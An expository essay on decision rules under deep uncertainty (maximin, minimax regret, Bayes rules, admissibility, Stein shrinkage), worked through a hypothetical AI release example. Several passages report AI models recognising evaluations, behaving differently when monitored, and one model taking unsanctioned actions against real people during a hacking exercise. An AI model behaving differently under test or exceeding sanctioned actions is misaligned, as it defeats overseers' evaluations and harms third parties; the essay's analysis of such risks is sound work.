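# Admissibility, minimax regret and Bayes rules as criteria for safety-critical AI decisions

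## Decisions about AI when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome depends on facts the chooser does not know. Most applications assume that someone can assign a sensible probability to each of those facts, as an insurer can for house fires. A company about to release a powerful AI system often cannot, and neither can the regulator deciding whether to allow the release, yet a mistake by either could cause irreversible harm. Theorists have proposed several formal rules for choosing without reliable probabilities, and these rules give different answers even in very small cases. The question is which rule best protects against catastrophic error.

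### The release example

Suppose a developer has finished an AI system and does not know whether it is sound or dangerous. These two possibilities are the *states*, the ways the world might be that affect the result of a choice. The developer has three options, called *acts*: release the system to everyone, release it in a restricted form (for example, to a few vetted customers under close monitoring), or withhold it. Each act has a *payoff* in each state, a number for how good the result would be. Withholding has a payoff of 0 in both states. Full release has a payoff of 100 if the system is sound and −1000 if it is dangerous. For restricted release, the payoffs are 60 and −80. Some writers use *losses*, which are payoffs with the sign reversed.

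The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, lists three things a planner has to settle before comparing policies: what counts as welfare, which actions are feasible, and what is known about their consequences. The release example stipulates the first two and leaves the third open. In the table, *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous.

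| Act | Payoff if sound | Payoff if dangerous | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected payoff | Rules that pick it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −1000 | −1000 | 1000 | 100 − 1100*p* | Bayes, if *p* is below 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Restricted release | 60 | −80 | −80 | 80 | 60 − 140*p* | Minimax regret; Bayes, if *p* is between 1/24 and 3/7 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Maximin; Bayes, if *p* is above 3/7 (42.9%) |

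A developer who follows *maximin* picks the act with the best worst-case payoff, which here is withholding. Under *minimax regret*, the developer instead picks the act with the smallest maximum regret. The *regret* of an act in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. If the system is sound, the best available payoff is 100, so restricted release has a regret of 40 and withholding 100. If it is dangerous, the best is 0, so full release has a regret of 1000 and restricted release 80. Restricted release has the smallest maximum regret, 80, provided the developer does not randomise between acts.

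Neither of these rules uses *p* at all. A Bayes rule does. It starts from a *prior*, the probabilities the decider gives to the states before some piece of evidence comes in, and with no evidence to wait for it amounts to taking the act with the highest *expected value*: multiply the payoff in each state by the probability of that state, and add. The two thresholds follow from comparing neighbouring acts. Full release gains 40 over restricted release if the system is sound and loses an extra 920 if it is dangerous, so it is better only when 40(1 − *p*) exceeds 920*p*, that is, when *p* is below 40/960, or 1/24. Restricted release gains 60 over withholding in the good case and loses 80 in the bad one, so it is better when 60(1 − *p*) exceeds 80*p*, which puts *p* below 60/140, or 3/7. (Full release also beats withholding up to 1/11, but by then restricted release is already ahead of both.)

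Underestimating *p* can reduce the expected payoff more than overestimating it. A developer who believes *p* is 2% when a better-informed figure would be 10% releases fully and gets an expected payoff of −10, which is 56 less than the 46 that restricted release would have given. A developer who believes 10% when the better-informed figure is 2% loses about 21.

The developer usually has some evidence before acting, such as the result of a safety test. A *decision rule* is a plan that assigns an act to each possible result. Suppose the test flags 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and the plan is to release fully on a clean result and withhold on a flag. The plan's *risk function* gives its expected loss in each state, which is −90 if the system is sound and 100 if it is dangerous. Calculating these losses doesn't require a prior. With a prior of 20% for danger,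 a clean result lowers the probability of danger to 2.7% and a flag raises it to 69%. These *posterior* probabilities fall on the right sides of the two thresholds, so for this prior the plan is a Bayes rule, meaning a decision rule with the lowest expected loss under some prior.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

"Risk" also has an older sense in this literature, as the name for one kind of situation. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, distinguish three kinds. Under risk, the decider knows the possible states, their consequences and the odds, as in a casino gamble. Under ambiguity, the odds are unknown, but somebody could in principle find them out. Under what they call uncertainty, the states and consequences are unclear and nobody can obtain the missing information. They report that Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms are the classic defence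 of maximising expected utility, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory in that last situation.

*Deep uncertainty* here means any situation in which nobody can defend a single probability distribution over the states. Other authors call this ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty. The term does not cover cases where the list of states omits the true one, which is a separate and worse problem.

A Bayesian can fairly reply that the developer needs to know only which of three intervals the probability falls in, not its exact value. If the prior could be anything from 10% to 30%, the vagueness is harmless because restricted release is best throughout that range. Deep uncertainty affects the decision when defensible estimates lie on both sides of 4.2% or of 42.9%, where the best choice changes. Whether estimates of AI harm are that uncertain is an empirical question.

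### Why estimates of AI harm are unreliable

Catastrophes that have not happened provide no frequencies from which to estimate their probability, so developers rely on judgement, which they tend to express in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes severe and pervasive misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend, across most settings) as "very unlikely" to be present undetected, and catastrophic harm from it, if it were present, as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. This wording does not settle whether "very unlikely" means above or below 1 in 24. Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in this report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out, and the size of that increase is just as hard to put into a calculation. Words may still be more honest than exact predictions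 based on assumptions nobody can support, which Manski calls "incredible certitude".

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight, and they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they thought the report's case fell well short of ruling out misalignment with any confidence. An estimate that depends on weak capabilities becomes less reliable as systems get stronger, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities are growing quickly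 and becoming harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months.

Forecasts of AI capabilities have also been poor, although they should be easier than forecasts of harm because benchmarks settle them within a year or two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a Millennium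 Prize-type mathematical problem was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize-type problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, and now considers that estimate far too low.

When an event given a 7% probability happens, that is weak evidence against the forecast, since about one in fourteen such events should happen. A whole profession missing by decades is stronger evidence that its forecasts are unreliable. The errors run in both directions, so a developer cannot correct for them by adjusting every forecast the same way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own very aggressive scenario and found that quantitative progress was at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. These forecasts all concern capability, and there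 is no comparable set of benchmarks for scoring forecasts of the harm that might follow from it.

Disagreement among experts is a separate problem, and it can persist even where evidence is plentiful. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has offered governments 10% as a reasonable figure for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion put the existential threat at more than 50%. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote both remarks in *The Problem*, and themselves expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. These figures are about AI in general rather than one product, so they cannot be used directly in the release example. But a spread this wide would change the decision there, since 10% calls for restricted release and anything over 50% for withholding.

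Sharing evidence does not always resolve uncertainty. METR staff had extensive non-public data from Anthropic when they studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the material that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

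The obvious remedy is to average the experts' probabilities, but equal weights are themselves a prior over experts and have to be justified. If one expert says 2% and another says 60%, the average is 31%, which leads to restricted release, an act that neither would choose. That may be a sensible compromise.

The remaining fault lies in the safety tests, whose results apply to deployment only if the system behaves there as it did under test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, has evidence that test behaviour is becoming a weaker guide to deployment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee intended behaviour and that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are eroding. The abstract of the underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*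 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are eroding faster than the institute had anticipated. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

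An incident from the summer of 2026 shows why the probability of harm can be hard to estimate. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, which could be improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Improved training would lower the probability of harm after release, whereas greater awareness of being evaluated would leave it roughly unchanged.

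In the release example, suppose the prior is still 20%, but some dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well, so that it flags only half of them instead of 90%. After a clean result, the probability of danger is then 12.2%, not 2.7%, and restricted release is the better act. A developer who trusts the advertised 90% releases fully, for an expected payoff of −34 instead of 43. The error is in the developer's reading of the evidence, not in the prior, but the wrong posterior becomes the prior for the next decision. Manski separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from problems of identification, which persist however large the sample gets. A thousand more runs of the same test would not correct the developer's error, because they would only measure more precisely how the system behaves under test.

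Some policy advisers have concluded that governments should rely less on prediction. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) write that policymakers can either act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may arrive too late to prevent harm. They present a *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with support from Mila, the Montreal AI institute. The guide proposes making society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, stopping harms from spreading and keeping the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves.

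In decision-theoretic terms, this is advice to improve the payoffs, since nobody can make the probabilities reliable. The advice has merit. If better defences halved the harm from full release of a dangerous system, from 1000 to 500, the threshold for full release would rise from 4.2% to 8.7%, and a developer who underestimated the danger would lose less. But the thresholds would remain, and somebody has to justify spending money on defences, so the policymaker still needs a rule for choosing.

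### Who is choosing

Developers and regulators face this problem when they decide whether to release an AI system, license it or pause its training. They can take weeks to decide, ask for another test and revise the list of acts they are choosing between, and they have to answer to others for the result. Their choice of rule therefore depends partly on what they could justify afterwards.

AI systems also make decisions of their own. An agent in the position of Mythos 5 faces a choice much like the release example on a smaller scale, because an action that is harmless against a simulated target does damage if the target is real. The agent can act, try something limited and reversible, or stop and ask, and it may have only seconds to choose, with nobody watching. People have to set its decision rule beforehand, through training or code, without knowing most of the situations in which it will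 apply. Unlike a regulator with a bad prior, who makes one bad decision at a time, a widely used model with a bad prior can make the same mistake in thousands of places before anyone notices the first, because every copy has that prior.

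## Admissibility and the complete class theorem

A developer who cannot defend any probability of danger can still reject a plan if another does at least as well whether the system is sound or dangerous, and better in at least one of those cases. The plans that remain are *admissible*. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory around 1940, proved that under certain conditions every admissible plan is a Bayes rule for some prior, even though the definition of admissibility does not mention the probabilities of the states. These conditions matter because people sometimes take the theorem to show that a rational agent must be Bayesian, a claim the next section discusses.

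### Dominance

R(θ, δ) is the expected loss of a decision rule δ in state θ, now averaged over both the observations and any randomisation in the rule. A rule δ′ *dominates* δ if R(θ, δ′) ≤ R(θ, δ) in every state and R(θ, δ′) < R(θ, δ) in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no available rule, randomised ones included, dominates it.

With three acts and two possible results of the safety test, the developer in the release example has nine non-randomised plans. One perverse plan is to withhold after a clean result and choose restricted release after a flag. If the system is sound, the test flags it 10% of the time, so the plan's expected payoff is 0.1 × 60 = 6. If the system is dangerous, the test flags it 90% of the time, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × (−80) = −72. The reverse plan, restricted release after a clean result and withholding after a flag, has expected payoffs of 0.9 × 60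 = 54 if the system is sound and 0.1 × (−80) = −8 if it is dangerous. It is better in both states, so it dominates the perverse plan whatever anyone believes about the danger.

The table gives all nine, with *p* as the probability of danger before the test.

| After a clean result | After a flag | Expected payoff if sound | Expected payoff if dangerous | Bayes rule when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
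| Full release | Full release | 100 | −1000 | below 1/208 (0.5%) |
| Full release | Restricted release | 96 | −172 | between 0.5% and 1/13 (7.7%) |
| Full release | Withhold | 90 | −100 | between 7.7% and 9/32 (28.1%) |
| Restricted release | Withhold | 54 | −8 | between 28.1% and 27/31 (87.1%) |
| Withhold | Withhold | 0 | 0 | above 87.1% |
| Restricted release | Restricted release | 60 | −80 | never |
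| Restricted release | Full release | 64 | −908 | never |
| Withhold | Full release | 10 | −900 | never |
| Withhold | Restricted release | 6 | −72 | never |

The five plans at the top are admissible. One of them is to release the system fully regardless of the test result, which loses 1000 if the system is dangerous. It is admissible because it earns 100 if the system is sound, and no other plan earns as much in that case. Admissibility alone therefore does not protect against catastrophe, since it excludes a plan only when another plan does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.

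### Why randomised rules have to count

Suppose the developer has no test but has a fourth act, a small pilot that pays 20 if the system is sound and −40 if it is dangerous. No single act dominates the pilot, since withholding is worse if the system is sound and both kinds of release are worse if it is dangerous. But the pilot is still inadmissible, because tossing a fair coin between restricted release and withholding has an expected payoff of 30 if the system is sound, which is 10 more than the pilot, and −40 if it is dangerous, which is the same.

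No prior makes the pilot the best choice either, because its expected payoff, 20 − 60*p*, beats withholding only when *p* is below 1/3 and restricted release only when *p* is above 1/2. If the definition of admissibility didn't include coin tosses, the pilot would be admissible without being a Bayes rule for any prior, and Wald's theorem would be false.

Always choosing restricted release, the sixth plan in the table, is also dominated. A plan that withholds after a flag and tosses a fair coin between full and restricted release after a clean result has expected payoffs of 72 and −54 in the two states, against 60 and −80 for always choosing restricted release. A company can do better without tossing a coin, so the argument holds even if no regulator would allow a release to be decided that way. Whatever the prior, the mixed plan has a higher expected payoff than always choosing restricted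 release. That payoff is the average of the expected payoffs of the two plans in the mix, and an average cannot exceed both of its parts, so at least one of those plans is also better than always choosing restricted release at that prior.

Mixing admissible plans can also produce an inadmissible one. For example, a coin toss between always releasing fully and always withholding yields 50 and −500 on average, and the plan that yields 54 and −8 dominates it. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, observe that averaging admissible models need not give an admissible one, and they recommend averaging the priors behind the models instead. If one adviser would always release because she puts *p* at 0.4% and another would always withhold because he puts it at 90%, the average prior is about 45%, which leads to the better plan.

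Rougier (2017) gives a related warning in *Statistical Decision Theory* that an admissible rule need not dominate a given inadmissible one. Showing that a rule is inadmissible establishes that a better rule exists, but doesn't identify it. For example, always withholding is admissible and always choosing restricted release is not, yet a developer who switched to withholding for that reason would give up 60 if the system is sound.

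### The proof for finitely many states

A *complete class* is a set of rules that contains, for each rule outside it, one that dominates that rule. An *essentially complete class* need only contain one that is at least as good in every state, so it can omit one of two rules with identical risk functions. With either kind, a decision maker can ignore the rules outside the class without accepting higher risk in any state.

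With *k* states, each rule has one expected loss per state, and these losses are the coordinates of a point *r* = (r₁, …, r_k). The *risk set* contains the points of all available rules, including the randomised ones. With two states it is a region of the plane, and better rules lie towards the lower left. Rougier proves the theorem from the shape of the risk set. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) also proves it this way, and its version runs as follows.

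1. The risk set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If two rules have the points *r* and *s*, a rule that follows one with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ has the point λ*r* + (1 − λ)*s*. Varying λ from 0 to 1 traces out the line.

2. An admissible rule lies on the lower boundary of the risk set. Call its point *r\**. If *r\** were in the interior, one could reduce every loss by a small amount and still be inside the set, and the rule at the new point would dominate. Now enlarge the set by adding every point that is worse than some point already in it. The enlarged set is still convex, and *r\** is still on its edge.

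3. A supporting line passes through *r\**. At any point on the edge of a convex set, there is a line (with more than two states, a hyperplane) that touches the set there and has the whole set on one side. In numbers, there are weights π₁, …, π_k, not all zero, such that π₁r₁ + … + π_k r_k is at least as large at every point of the enlarged set as it is at *r\**. No weight can be negative. Raising the loss of *r\** in state *j* by any amount *t* gives another point of the enlarged set, so *t*π_j cannot be below zero.

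4. The weights give a prior. Divide each by their sum, so that they add up to 1. They are now a probability distribution over the states, and the inequality in step 3 means that no rule has a lower expected loss under it than the rule at *r\**. The admissible rule is a Bayes rule.

In the release example, withholding after a flag and releasing fully after a clean result yields (90, −100), while the more cautious plan yields (54, −8). Switching to the cautious plan loses 36 if the system is sound and gains 92 if it is dangerous. The supporting line along this edge therefore has weights of 92 for sound and 36 for dangerous. Dividing by their sum, 128, gives 71.9% and 28.1%, the prior at which the two plans tie. Many supporting lines touch the risk set at a corner, so each admissible plan in the table is optimal over an interval of priors. None of the four steps assumes anything about anyone's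 beliefs.

To conclude that the Bayes rules form a complete class, we also need every dominated rule to be dominated by an admissible one. This holds when there are finitely many acts and observations. The points at least as good as the dominated rule's point then form a closed and bounded region, and the point there with the smallest total loss is admissible, since any rule that dominated it would have a smaller total. With infinitely many acts, the condition can fail. *Decision Theory* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, has an exercise in which the decision maker picks any positive number *a* and loses 1/*a*. A larger number is always better, so no choice is admissible.

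### From Bayes rules back to admissibility

Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability. If another rule δ′ dominated such a Bayes rule δ, its loss would be no greater than that of δ in any state and strictly smaller in at least one. A rule's expected loss is the average of its losses across states, weighted by their prior probabilities. Since all these probabilities are positive, δ′ would have a lower expected loss than δ, which contradicts the assumption that δ is a Bayes rule.

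The last step fails if some state has zero probability. Suppose the developer can add an emergency shutdown to full release that halves the harm from a dangerous system and has no downside. Full release with the shutdown yields 100 if the system is safe and −500 if it is dangerous, so it dominates full release without it. But a developer who gives danger zero probability expects 100 from both versions, so both are Bayes rules under that prior. Any positive probability of danger would give the version with the shutdown a higher expected payoff. *Decision Theory* proves that a rule that is the only Bayes rule for its prior is admissible even if the prior has zeros, because any rule that dominated it would also be a Bayes rule.

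The prior in step 4 cannot always be positive everywhere, and Polson and Zantedeschi are careful to allow zeros. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, cite a classical result that zeros are avoidable if there are finitely many states and every rule is a mixture from a finite list, as in the release example. With an infinite list, the risk set can have a curved edge. If it is a disc, for instance, its leftmost point is admissible, but the only supporting line there is vertical and gives one of the two states zero weight. Rougier's claim that the admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for positive priors whenever there are finitely many states is therefore slightly too strong.

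### Infinitely many states

Many unknowns have infinitely many possible values. A system's failure rate, for example, could be any number between 0 and 1. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, defends working with finite sets because a digital computer has only finitely many states, so finite sets represent or closely approximate whatever it handles. That is reasonable for software, but standard statistical models have continuous unknowns, for which the theorem needs extra conditions.

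Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that the Bayes rules are essentially complete if the set of states is *compact* (roughly, closed and bounded), the risk of every rule varies continuously with the state, and the risk set contains its lower boundary. The proof uses the same geometry as before, plus a theorem that turns the supporting hyperplane into a prior. The converse also needs continuity, because a rival that is better at one isolated state might not improve the average, since that state can have probability zero. If risks are continuous, the rival is also better at all nearby states, and a prior that covers the whole space gives this neighbourhood positive probability.

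These conditions exclude some ordinary problems. Suppose someone measures an unknown number θ once, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. The obvious estimate is the measurement *x*. It is admissible, but it is not a Bayes rule for any prior, because θ could be any real number. Duanmu and Roy (2016) review this result in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*.

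Statisticians have restored the link between admissible rules and Bayes rules by broadening the definition of a Bayes rule. One extension includes limits of Bayes rules. Under a normal prior centred on 0 with variance *K*, the Bayes estimate is *x* multiplied by *K*/(*K* + 1), which approaches *x* as *K* grows. Another extension allows *improper priors*, whose total weight is infinite. If every point on the line gets equal weight, applying Bayes' theorem mechanically gives a posterior centred on *x*. Under further conditions on the model and the loss, every admissible estimate is either a limit of Bayes estimates or a Bayes estimate for an improper prior. But rules of either kind can be inadmissible.

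### Stein's example

The best-known failure of admissibility occurs when estimating several unknown numbers at once. Suppose *n* numbers are each measured once with independent normal error of variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Using each measurement as the estimate of its number gives an expected loss of *n*, whatever the true numbers are. Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* that this method is admissible for one or two numbers and inadmissible for three or more.

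Five years later, James and Stein's *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* gave an explicit formula for a better estimate, which multiplies every measurement by 1 − (*n* − 2)/*S*, where *S* is the sum of the squared measurements. For measurements of 2, 1 and 2, *S* is 9 and the factor is 8/9, so the estimates are about 1.78, 0.89 and 1.78. If all the true numbers are zero, the expected loss is 2, however large *n* is. The expected loss rises towards *n* as the true numbers get larger, but never reaches *n*.

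Stein explained informally that measurement error adds about *n* to the sum of squares, so the measurements taken together are almost certainly too large when *n* is large, and shrinking them corrects for this. *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012) points out that this argument does not show why the change comes at exactly three dimensions. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a Bayesian interpretation, in which starting from a normal prior and estimating its variance from the data produces a result that closely resembles the James–Stein formula. The face-value estimate instead comes from the improper prior with equal weight everywhere, and it is admissible only in one or two dimensions.

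The example shows a risk of using dominance as a safety standard, because the loss is a total and a total can conceal a serious error. Stein worked out roughly how large such an error can be, using 100 unknown numbers, of which one is 10 and the rest are 0. The squared measurements then add up to about 200, so the formula roughly halves every measurement. Total squared error falls from 100 to about 50, but the estimate of the large number drops to about 5, and its squared error rises from 1 to about 25. Stein noted that such a concentration of error "may be intolerable" for some purposes. If the 100 numbers were estimates of separate hazards, the dominating rule would understate the only serious one by half. Stein also thought that little or no improvement on the face-value estimate might be possible if the loss were the largest single error instead of the total.

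Averages can also conceal rare large losses. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) reports 100 million simulated draws with three unknown numbers, all truly zero. The James–Stein estimate has the lower expected loss, but its losses are not lower in the stronger sense that, for every threshold, the chance of exceeding it is no higher. The reason is visible in the formula. If all the measurements happen to be close to zero, *S* is tiny, the factor is a huge negative number and the estimates are far off. A modified version that never lets the factor fall below zero does seem to pass the stronger test. (The original James–Stein estimate is itself inadmissible.)

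James and Stein proved that shrinkage also helps under a broad family of losses that flatten out as errors grow, so these results don't depend on a loss that can grow without limit. They were responding to some people who suspected otherwise.

### Extended admissibility and infinitesimal priors

Duanmu and Roy restored the connection with Bayes rules by weakening admissibility slightly and allowing more priors. A rule is *extended admissible* if no other rule is better by at least some fixed margin in every state. The face-value estimate is extended admissible for any *n*. Under a normal prior with variance *K*, its expected loss is *n*/(*K* + 1) above the minimum, and this gap approaches zero as *K* grows. If another rule were better by a fixed margin in every state, its expected loss would fall below the minimum for large enough *K*, which is impossible.

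Duanmu and Roy's main theorem uses nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematical logic that adds *infinitesimals* to the number system, including positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. A nonstandard prior can give a state an infinitesimal probability. They proved that a rule with finite risk is extended admissible if and only if its expected loss under some nonstandard prior is within an infinitesimal of the minimum. The theorem holds without assuming that the states form a compact space or that risks are continuous. When both conditions do hold, they used the theorem to prove that the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for ordinary priors. In a later paper with Schrittesser, they proved that a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule, among the ordinary rules, for a nonstandard prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal probability.

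An infinitesimal probability of danger justifies the developer's use of the emergency shutdown, which entails no loss, but not restricted release. Forgoing full release gives up 40 if the system is sound and saves only an infinitesimal multiple of 920 in expectation. Priors of this kind allow admissible rules to be described as Bayesian again, but a developer who holds one will risk any finite catastrophe for any ordinary gain.

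### Admissible by which standard

Polson and Zantedeschi use a simple forecasting problem to show how a sensible-looking method can be inadmissible. A forecaster sees *n* yes-or-no outcomes, *S* of them "yes", and must state the probability that the next one is "yes". The loss is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The obvious forecast is the observed frequency, *S*/*n*. But if none of the *n* outcomes is "yes", this forecast is zero, and a "yes" on the next trial brings an infinite loss. This can happen whenever the true probability is strictly between 0 and 1, so the expected loss is then infinite. The Bayes forecast (*S* + ½)/(*n* + 1), which comes from the standard Jeffreys prior, always has a finite expected loss and so dominates the observed frequency.

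Suppose a developer has released ten comparable systems, all of them sound. The observed frequency of dangerous systems is 0, which favors full release of the next one if there is no test. The Bayes forecast is ½ ÷ 11, or 4.5%, just above the threshold of 1/24 (about 4.2%) at which restricted release becomes better. This result is sensitive to both the data and the prior. One more sound system would lower the forecast to exactly 1/24, where the two acts tie, while a uniform prior would have given 8.3% after ten. Dominance is a good reason not to forecast zero, but it does not determine which positive number to use.

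The observed frequency is also self-consistent. If the outcomes followed the forecaster's stated probabilities, the expected value of the next forecast would equal the current one, so a forecaster who checked the method against its own predictions would find nothing to correct. Polson and Zantedeschi conclude that this kind of self-consistency is not sufficient for admissibility. They acknowledge that their proof needs the infinite loss, and this particular argument does not work with a bounded loss.

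Polson and Zantedeschi argue more broadly that admissibility is relative to a criterion. They compare dominance in expected loss with three other standards: a sequential test must control its error rate whenever someone chooses to stop and look, a set of predictions must contain the truth at a stated rate without being needlessly wide, and a repeated strategy's average loss must approach the best achievable over time. For every ordered pair of these four standards, they construct a system that meets the first and fails the second. In practice, they have in mind an AI model that its developers train on one standard, monitor with a second and give an uncertainty estimate built to a third. The same system can meet all of the standards, and they do not claim that the standards conflict in practice. But a proof that the monitor rarely raises false alarms is not evidence that the model's predictions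 are admissible.

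## Whether the theorem shows that a rational agent must be Bayesian

The argument from the complete class theorem to Bayesianism has two premises: a rational agent never follows a dominated rule, and, by the theorem, every undominated rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. The conclusion is that a rational agent acts on a prior and maximises expected value. If that is right, a developer who refuses to give a probability of danger is either making an avoidable mistake or using a probability without admitting it.

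Wald's theorem made statisticians more interested in Bayesian methods in the 1950s, according to *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That interest eventually led to axiomatic theories in which a rational agent acts as if it had a prior and a loss function. Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, explains the argument in detail on the same forum and prefers it to the better-known *Dutch book* argument. In that argument, if someone's betting odds break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Demski objects that belief is not the same as willingness to bet, and that losses in imaginary games are a weak reason to change real decisions. The complete class theorem instead identifies a better option in the problem the agent actually faces. Manski shares this distrust of hypothetical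 choices but also dismisses the theorem, which Demski thinks is a mistake.

The first premise is hard to reject once the payoffs are settled, but settling them assumes part of the conclusion. Dominance compares expected payoffs within each state, so the agent must already be willing to average over test errors and coin tosses. For example, the plan that involves a coin toss after a clean result dominates always choosing restricted release. If the system is dangerous, that plan has a 5% chance of losing 1000, whereas restricted release never loses more than 80. A developer who wants to cap the loss would not consider that plan an improvement.

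A Bayesian would answer that 1000 must then understate how bad the developer thinks the catastrophe is. This is fair, because if the harm were above 4400, always choosing restricted release would be admissible. But the reply assumes that the developer can put every outcome on one numerical scale. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who cannot say how many lives would outweigh a given benefit.

### A different prior for each problem

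The theorem guarantees only that an undominated rule is optimal under some prior. It doesn't show that the agent holds that prior or used any prior at all. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) make this objection to all arguments of this kind. They point out that the prior that rationalises a decision afterwards might have nothing to do with the beliefs the agent consciously endorses.

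The theorem also does not require agents to act on the beliefs they have. Suppose a developer with no test believes the probability of danger is 1% and withholds the system anyway. Withholding gives up an expected payoff of 89 by the developer's own estimate, but it is not dominated, because it is the best act if the system is dangerous.

Minimax regret also meets the theorem's condition, since the rules it selects here are Bayes rules for some prior. If the developer has no test but may randomise, it selects restricted release with probability 5/7 and withholding otherwise, which is a Bayes rule only for a prior of 42.9%. If a test is available, it selects withholding after a flag and, after a clean result, full release about 30% of the time and restricted release otherwise. That is a Bayes rule only for a prior of 28.1%, so the prior changes when a test becomes available, before anyone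 has run it. Both figures come from the payoffs and, in the second case, the test's error rates, so neither is an estimate of the danger.

The Bayesian can reply that using a different prior for each problem can lower the total payoff when the problems depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose the developer must decide about one market today and about a second market of equal size after the test, and the payoffs add up. Applying minimax regret to each decision separately gives a total expected payoff of 107.5 if the system is sound and −92.5 if it is dangerous. The developer could instead choose restricted release today and, in the second market, choose restricted release after a clean result and withhold the system after a flag. This gives 114 and −88, which is better in both states, so the original pair of choices is dominated even though each choice is admissible on its own.

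This reply shows that an agent should apply its rule to related decisions together, but not that the rule must be expected value under a prior the agent believes. Minimax regret, applied to both markets at once, picks almost exactly the better pair. Clifton and DiGiovanni describe another possibility, in which the agent keeps a set of priors, uses it to narrow down the permissible plans, and picks among them by a further rule such as minimax regret. They argue that such an agent can also avoid sure losses, though they accept in the comments that one that keeps recomputing its plan needs an extra check against its earlier point of view.

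### Probability or severity

Even if an agent maximises expected value, its prior cannot be inferred from its choices alone. Suppose one developer puts the probability of danger at 1% but counts every payoff in the dangerous state tenfold, so that full release loses 10,000 there and restricted release loses 800. A second developer uses the original payoffs and puts the probability at about 9.2%. The two developers will always make the same choice.

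To see why, let an act pay *S* if the system is sound and *D* if it is dangerous. Its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*S* + *pD*. Multiplying the dangerous-state payoffs by *k* changes this to (1 − *p*)*S* + *kpD*. Now divide by 1 − *p* + *kp*. This number is positive and the same for every act, so the ranking of the acts stays as it was, and the result is the expected payoff under the original scale with a new prior:

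*p*′ = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

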